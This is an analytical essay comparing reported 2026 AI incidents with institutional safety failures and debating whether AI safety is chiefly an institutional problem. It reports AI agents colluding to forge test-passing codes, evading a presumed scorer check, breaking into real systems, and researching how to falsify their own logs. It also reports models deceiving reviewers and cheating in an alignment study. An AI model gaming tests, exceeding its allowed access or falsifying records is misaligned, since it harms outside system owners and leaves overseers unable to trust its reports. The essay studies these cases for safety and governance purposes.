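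Vaughan's sequence never started here, because nobody saw the signal. In some runs Claude's written reasoning identified the targets as real, but no one at either company was reading those records while the tests ran. The case resembles the Dutch "1x1" tick more than the O-rings, because two organizations had different ideas about the state of a system and each apparently trusted the other to have it right. Anthropic accepts that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped.

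The company calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", the harness being the software and instructions around the model. A false statement in the instructions is a good explanation for much of what happened. It explains less about the four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company and continued anyway. In two of those runs, though, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Another model, Mythos 5, considered early on that it might be on the real internet and that its plan would then be a real attack. It rejected the idea, partly because the system clock showed 2026. The third model, which was unreleased, stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

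How a company classifies an incident can decide who learns from it. At the Post Office, a shortfall classed as theft went to investigators rather than engineers. Anthropic avoided the mistake of treating the breaches as purely an operational matter, which would have meant fixing the connection and leaving the models alone. It promised more training to discourage models from going to the lengths Mythos 5 had. It was also discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), found it encouraging that Anthropic had searched its records and published the results.

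### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The original version, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. PC Gamer quotes its promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the safety procedures. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that promise.

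Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for rewriting the policy, although its announcement did not mention the pledge to pause:

- The thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer easily argue that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high.
- Governments had been slow to act, and politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth.
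- The strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. It cited a RAND report that called the highest standard of security for a model's weights "currently not possible".

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, identifies the main justification as a collective action problem. Catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does, so a company that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported by Firstpost.

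Of the episodes at either company, this one comes closest to Vaughan's formal steps. The signal was that models were approaching the thresholds. A review followed, and then an official written decision allowed work to continue where the old rule could have stopped it. The new policy also replaced some binding commitments with public goals that the company grades itself on. Zvi, a blogger who follows AI safety closely, complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" and that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

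But normalization also requires people to start to see the danger as acceptable, and Anthropic did not claim that its models had become less dangerous. It argued that stopping while other developers continued would not help. NASA's engineers thought that an eroded O-ring was safe to fly with, whereas Anthropic's reasoning resembles Perrow's "calculated risk" and the economic pressure in Rasmussen's diagram. The ambiguity of the tests is the weakest of its reasons for relaxing a rule, since doubt about whether a model is dangerous is normally a reason for caution. Anthropic says it did apply the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases.

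The new policy makes later slippage easier to detect in one respect. Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months that describes any gap between its own safeguards and those it recommends for the whole industry, and in some circumstances outside experts must review the report. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by July 8. Anyone can compare the versions to see whether the requirements are getting stricter or looser, which no postmaster could do with the Post Office's standards for prosecution.

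### The pauses and the shelved release

A company that had come to accept warning signs would be unlikely to stop work because of them. OpenAI shut down the research model on July 25. In August it slowed its wider program, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the most serious level of cyber capability in the company's risk framework.

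In September another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a monitoring model caught it, and OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months. Training resumed on October 1, with the models cut off from the internet.

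OpenAI has changed its rules for responding to warnings more than its training schedule. On June 27 the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the plan OpenAI published in August, staff who receive a serious alert must pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. By November the company had also built a central system, Control Room, that can stop any research run within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, every model it covers stops. On paper, the 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas before the Challenger launch it fell on the engineers who wanted to stop. If a monitor raised a false alarm every hour, staff would probably get into the habit of clearing alerts just before the 30 minutes ran out.

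OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September because it did not stay within its authorized scope as well as the company wanted, or report accurately enough on its work. OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The decision to hold back 6.1 is fairly strong evidence against normalization, since it had a real commercial cost and many users might never have noticed the defect in the model's behavior. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders could check whether 6.2 met the standard that 6.1 had missed, but Bloomberg's account of the launch does not compare the two on that point.

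Holding back a release would not have protected Hugging Face, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for release. Anthropic made a similar point in November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). This Brazilian article reports on Axios interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at the two companies. Staff said that some unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market and harder to control, and that some might never reach the public. Neither company has announced a general halt. People who tell reporters they are worried have evidently not come to see the behavior as normal, but Thiokol's engineers were also worried, and Challenger was launched anyway.

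Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, revealed another delay on November 30. The company had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that no incident had prompted the delay and that its purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers have moved from increasing the models' capabilities to safety-related work, more than 100 other employees are following, and the company will extend the delay if it is dissatisfied in January. The delay was voluntary and came nine months after Anthropic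 dropped its promise to pause.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* criticizes Anthropic's delay of pretraining. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic had already listed the delay among the risks to investors in the October prospectus for its stock market listing. Meanwhile it kept releasing products, including two models ten days before the listing. The writer accepts that the delay is real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but objects that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume.

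That is a fair objection to relying on voluntary pauses, but it does not show that Anthropic is ignoring warnings. It suggests that a pause should count as evidence against normalization only if the company changes something before resuming and would stay stopped if the change did not work. OpenAI met the first condition in October when it removed internet access. Neither company has yet had to show that it would meet the second.

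Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". If she is right, the companies cannot count on years of increasingly obvious warning signs like those NASA received and still misjudged.

### Many interacting agents and Perrow's conditions

The government scandals mostly did not meet Perrow's criteria for a normal accident, because officials could understand what was going wrong and had years to stop it. The Hugging Face attack fits his idea of complexity much better. One internal server was a common-mode connection, because it supplied software to the agents and also became their meeting place. OpenAI attributes the attack to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", in which impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents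 combined.

METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as passing the test. Most did not simply submit the codes, because they reasoned that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built such a check, so much of the agents' joint effort, including the attack, went into getting around a safeguard that did not exist. It is hard to imagine a hazard analysis predicting this interaction.

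The events were also hard to understand afterwards. METR's team had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. The team first thought the word PHASEONE meant a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned that it was an agent's name only on its third visit to OpenAI. By comparison, Fujitsu's engineers needed three days to find the cause of a recurring fault in Horizon.

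The attack was less clearly a case of tight coupling. Events moved far faster than in any benefits office: more than 50 agents joined the board within a few hours of the first message on July 8, and the attack began on July 11. But OpenAI could have ended the test at any moment without harm, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island could not safely abandon a hot reactor. Nobody used this slack because nobody was watching. The coupling was tighter for Hugging Face, which could not switch off the agents. Similarly, the Dutch reclaims left families with less time than the ministry had.

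Perrow would also ask whether a careful organization running the same system would eventually have had the same kind of accident. A careful developer would probably have stopped the test on June 27, so this attack was avoidable. Similar accidents may be harder to avoid in the long run. The September episode took a different route from July's, and if each new model takes a different route, closing the last one gives limited protection.

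Adding monitors could help, but Perrow warned that extra safety devices also make a system more complex. The Hugging Face agents researched ways to falsify their own records. METR found successful falsification, all of it small-scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. These statements could both be true if they concern different copies of the records. Which copies were falsified matters a great deal to a company that relies on one model to read what another has written.

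### Where the comparison with the scandals weakens

The speed of disclosure is the most obvious difference. About eight weeks passed between the first warning that OpenAI's staff are known to have seen and the company's public statement, and Anthropic published its findings a week after starting its review. The Post Office took about two decades. OpenAI does not deserve all the credit, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and would have kept looking for the culprit. Still, the lesson spread much more readily than the lessons of Robodebt did within the Australian public service. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Meta also reported within weeks that its models had broken into real systems during testing.

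Competition is another difference, and it can either discourage or encourage caution. The three government bodies had no rivals, so they had no reason to fear that caution would cost them their position. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is a stronger version of the production pressure Vaughan found at NASA. But employees and customers can also choose a company for its safety record, whereas postmasters could not take their contracts to a competitor of the Post Office. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to take an interest in the practice. Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing to build superintelligence while setting a good example also encourages others to race.

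Outside scrutiny also came sooner. METR published its investigation six weeks after the attack. By then, Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents. But OpenAI set the limits of METR's work and could remove non-public information from its report, although METR says the redactions removed almost nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It also acknowledges that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. The Post Office's investigators, Second Sight, had similarly depended on the organization they were investigating. According to The Decoder, METR now wants independent researchers to investigate what causes such incidents, including whether particular training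 runs reinforced the behavior, and to assess whether the developer's remedies would work.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the developers had no dependent group to blame, whereas postmasters and benefit claimants depended on the organizations that accused them and discounted their evidence. Hugging Face had its own engineers and logs and could speak publicly, and OpenAI had no contract under which it could make Hugging Face pay. It is much harder for a company in that position to maintain a false account for years.

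That protection covers only victims who know something has happened. The two organizations that Anthropic first managed to reach had not noticed that Claude had broken in. Code that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the owners had no reason to think their systems were part of an AI company's test. These people were not customers, so they could not switch to another developer as a dissatisfied customer can.

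## The claim that AI safety is chiefly an institutional problem

The developers could probably have prevented most of the 2026 break-ins either by watching their tests more closely or by training models to stop once they reached a real company's systems. One school of researchers puts far more weight on organizational changes like the first. These researchers apply system safety, the engineering discipline behind Leveson's methods, to AI, and they hold that most AI safety research focuses too much on the model.

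### Three strengths of the claim

The school's claim comes in three strengths, which need different evidence:

- Institutions matter too, because some causes of harm lie outside the model.
- Institutions offer most of the leverage, so the same effort prevents more harm when people spend it on organizations than on models.
- Work on models is mostly misdirected, because it cannot produce safety.

Raji and Dobbe (2024) hold the mildest version of this claim in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*. They looked for real cases of three problems from an influential 2016 list of technical research problems, and found that the list helped to describe the cases but left out much of what had gone wrong. In one case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software had failed to identify her, and the safety driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could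 check afterwards how their drivers had behaved, but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe overstate the official finding when they write that American investigators declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the cause. As Dobbe (2022) reports in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, the investigators named the driver's conduct as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors.

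Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) come closest to the claim about leverage in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is a common measure of how well a model classifies.) They accept that properties such as robustness and good benchmark results are "necessary for responsible design", and say they do not dismiss technical work. But they want organizations, incentives and culture to count as primary engineering concerns. In places they go further and reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, especially when these distract from how people and machines interact in existing systems.

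The harshest text is Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote. Dobbe argues that the experts confused safety with the reliability of a model's outputs, and that the heavy emphasis on correcting finished models "can easily be misguided". He concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron. He accepts, though, that training a model on human feedback may make it more reliable.

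Dobbe advises many safety-critical users to avoid general-purpose AI and build simpler models. This is an institutional decision, but the reason for it is that nobody understands large models well enough to design a safe system around them. If researchers came to understand these models, his case against using them would weaken. The strongest version of the claim that AI safety is chiefly an institutional problem therefore depends on a problem with the models remaining unsolved.

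### Why testing a model cannot establish safety

The school's central argument is that whether something causes a loss depends on both its behavior and its surroundings. Testing a model alone leaves out most of those surroundings, so a model can pass every test and still do harm in use, or fail some tests and be part of a system that harms nobody.

Dobbe gives two examples of how a system's safety can differ from the accuracy of its models. Weather models make mistakes, but flying remains safe because crews receive real-time measurements and have trained for sudden changes. Facial recognition can work almost perfectly and still help a malicious government persecute a minority.

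Kroll and colleagues describe a subtler case, an American model that identified high-risk patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of a patient's past treatment as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend less on health care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. Predicting costs more accurately would not have corrected the mistake.

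The school's argument that institutions offer more leverage than models rests on the further point that an organization decides whether a correct result has any effect. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department ran a stress test showing how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, then changed the assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. A better risk model would have helped little, because the department was prepared to change the assumptions when it disliked the result.

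The opposite happened when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It acted on tests in which the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor, according to the Wall Street Journal's report quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The school would approve, but OpenAI could do so only because someone had developed tests that detected the deception.

### What the three scandals add

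The scandals support the school on one important point, that grave harm does not require an advanced model. Robodebt used only simple division, and it would have raised the same unlawful debts with flawless code. A modern language model might have warned the department about the legal problem, but the department had already ignored that warning from officials at Social Services in 2014.

The Dutch affair also supports the school, although Dobbe's description of it needs correcting. He uses it well to illustrate a controller's need for a goal, the power to act, feedback and a process model. The tax administration based decisions on illegitimate inputs, did not know how those decisions affected families and had no safeguards to stop the harm. But he also writes that AI systems clearly played "a central role" in the harm, whereas the all-or-nothing rule caused most of the financial damage. Correcting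 this makes the affair stronger evidence for the power of institutions and weaker evidence about AI.

Dobbe's chapter also describes a case in which an institution worked. SyRI, a separate Dutch government system, built risk profiles to detect benefit and tax fraud. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI and the law behind it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. The passage he quotes criticizes the law for not saying which facts could justify treating someone as a higher risk. A court can stop a harmful system on grounds like these without knowing how often the system's model is wrong.

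### Where the inference fails

The scandals show that bad institutions are enough to cause a disaster, but not that good institutions are enough to prevent one, since disasters can have other causes.

An AI agent is a different kind of component from the software in the scandals. A careful lawyer could have stopped Robodebt by reading its rule. But the people responsible for an agent cannot work out its next action from the instructions they gave it, so a lawyer would have had no comparable rule to check before the 2026 break-ins.

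Kroll and colleagues reply that engineers have long dealt with software that surprises them. Their example is site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps large internet services running. Its main tool is the error budget, under which a service with a 99.9% availability target can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If it uses up those minutes, the team holds back new features until the service is stable. Leaders agree to the limit in advance and make it hard to override. AI developers could copy this advance commitment. But an error budget is unreliable if the system being measured can alter the count. An overloaded server drops requests at the same rate whether or not anyone is counting, whereas in July some of OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify their own records.

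Another problem is that the three government scandals are well known because inquiries found that institutions had failed, so they can't show how often models are to blame. Suppose that 30 automated systems cause scandals, ten because careless organizations ran them and 20 because a model did something that a careful organization hadn't expected. Anyone who studied only the first ten would find an institutional cause every time, although institutions caused only a third of the scandals. The famous disasters that Kroll and colleagues use, such as Challenger and Chernobyl, have the same limitation.

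Raji and Dobbe come nearer to a fair test because they started from a list of technical problems. They conclude that the causes reported in their cases are hardly ever technological malfunctions. But they discuss only a handful of cases, and in both of the fatal car crashes they describe, Uber's and the 2016 crash that killed a Tesla driver, the software failed to recognize what was in front of it. The Tesla could not tell the white side of a truck from the sky. A better detector would probably have saved both people, and so would an attentive driver. Investigators can nearly always find an organizational cause as well, since every component belongs to some organization.

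The claim about leverage also needs evidence that institutional remedies work, and there is less of it than the school's confidence suggests. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge this. For example, many developers now publish structured documentation of their models and datasets, but little research has examined whether this makes anyone safer. In experiments, appointing someone to argue against a decision has limited effects when the dissent is not sincere. These gaps are reasons to study institutions more closely, as Kroll and colleagues propose, and they apply equally to anyone who thinks institutional reform is the safer bet.

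### The reply from STAMP

The school has a good answer to the objection about unpredictable agents. STAMP has never assumed that components are reliable, and its constraints are meant to keep a component's mistakes from causing harm. Raji and Dobbe therefore think people should expect models to fail and judge the safeguards around them.

The best safeguard removes the hazard altogether. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, so nobody has to predict which website an agent might attack during training. This changes the system around the model, and as long as the isolation holds, it protects outsiders about as well whether the model behaves well or badly.

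The reply starts from one of Dobbe's own conditions, that a human controller should have a model of how the AI behaves as well as of the process. A page of arithmetic was enough to describe how Robodebt behaved. For a large learned model, people have to find out how it behaves by testing it, reading its internal states or checking whether its written reasoning reflects what it does. All of this is work on the AI models themselves. Without it, nobody knows whether the feedback in the control diagram is true.

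Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring system uses classifiers to inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step. The classifiers pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Whether to pay that is an institutional decision, and a careless company would not. But the monitoring does little if the classifiers do not recognize a model that is planning to cheat.

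Containment also requires knowledge of the model, because a barrier that held one model may not hold its successor. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), teams of the company's strongest models therefore keep trying to break out. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on isolation and monitoring. Once people use the model for practical work, alignment matters more, because an agent with no access to anything is not much use. Cutting off the internet therefore suits a training cluster but not a product that handles someone's email.

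Kroll and colleagues leave open whether STAMP can be carried over to AI systems, which often learn from examples instead of following written procedures, and whether its tools would have to change. Their uncertainty seems justified, because a developer can learn from STAMP that it needs an accurate picture of the model, but not how to get one.

### What work on models has achieved

If work on models were mostly misdirected, attempts to correct their behavior should do little more than raise scores on the tests used to guide those attempts. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), by researchers from Anthropic, its fellows program and the University of California, Berkeley, offers a fairly direct check. The researchers had AI agents try to correct ten kinds of bad behavior in other models, including deception, reward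 hacking and giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, used it on a small open model for about 30 minutes, and sent the result to a separate evaluator. On each of three to five benchmarks, the evaluator calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

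share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap. The evaluator then took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. Closing 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third gives 43%, whereas an ordinary average would give 63%. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

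The leading method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The chosen methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they also beat the baseline in almost every comparison in longer simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behavior. These results are evidence against the idea that such training only teaches a model to pass its tests.

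The comparison with people is less convincing. The researchers collected ideas from 28 specialists, covering seven of the failures. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. But the specialists had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points and do not treat the comparison as direct.

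In a test closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and 2,400 examples, that version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after full training.

The study has the limits the school would predict. The agents could work only on failures that people already knew how to measure, and the measurements are proxies for behavior in real use. Nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. Kroll and colleagues suggest that technical fixes attract attention partly because they are easier to score, and Chen and colleagues did choose these failures partly because benchmarks existed for them.

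The study also needed institutional controls to be credible. Each agent had to write down its method before seeing any result, and the operating system kept the hidden benchmark out of its reach. Even so, the researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent simply resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a better score by chance, but eight involved attempts to mislead the reviewer. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder would put more strain on the controls.

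OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited internal trial of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured, which supports the school's argument that testing a model in advance cannot establish its safety. OpenAI paused access, an institutional response. It then used what it had learned to write new tests, improve the model's alignment and monitor whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Neither the pause nor the retraining would have been adequate alone.

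### Safety cases

A safety case can combine the two kinds of work. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long written them. Anthropic has published sketches of such arguments for AI, using a definition from Britain's AI Safety Institute under which a system must be "safe for a given application in a given environment". This definition supports the school's main point, since it means a developer cannot write a safety case about a model in isolation.

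A safety argument may still depend heavily on the model. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) relies on a training method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. It claims that this training can limit the proportion of a model's outputs that are misaligned, as long as the model does not deliberately underperform during training, and that continued training would maintain the limit after release. The sketch offers this argument only for low-stakes uses, where a few mistakes are acceptable. If the limit were 1%, a model that gave 10,000 answers a day could give 100 bad ones, which might be tolerable in a homework helper but not in a system that issues debt notices. Someone has to decide which uses count as low-stakes, since facts about the model don't settle that, but showing that the model did not deliberately underperform during training requires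 evidence about the model itself.

On September 29, OpenAI proposed its own approach for the reinforcement learning stage of training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, alignment training should avoid rewarding models for cheating, containment should keep them away from outside systems, and monitoring should spot misbehavior and pause the run automatically. OpenAI also wants developers to store agents' records where nobody can alter them, and to track whether models realize they are being tested. The proposal does not cover the use of finished models.

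Suppose, using invented numbers, that agents try to reach an outside system in 100 of 10,000 training runs, that containment stops 99% of these attempts, and that monitoring catches 90% of the rest. One attempt gets through, with a one in ten chance of going unnoticed. Better alignment training that cut the attempts to ten would make an unnoticed escape ten times rarer. But agents clever enough to get past containment may also be good at hiding. If monitoring caught only half of them, unnoticed escapes would be five times as common as first calculated. Almost every number here depends on how a particular model behaves in a particular environment, so neither testing the model alone nor reviewing the company's procedures could supply it.

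OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each increase in capability brings new and complex behavior. By November it listed them among the processes it had introduced, and a model had to pass a safety review before internal use and again before release. The bodies that may check these decisions are the company's own advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The Post Office similarly thought it could assess Horizon itself. According to Zvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, which would add a check from outside each company but not from outside the industry.

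OpenAI's leaders have since given the school an argument it had not made in this form. At the end of November, a few hours after Amodei published proposals for legislation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. On that view, fully solving the model-level problem would not be enough. They propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and want each company to prove that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a set limit.

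The proposal also faces the measurement problem. The criteria for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the models, and OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. To set the limits, the company favors a combination of tests built around perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI computed the scores it published for its own models with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Altman and Brockman also leave open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.
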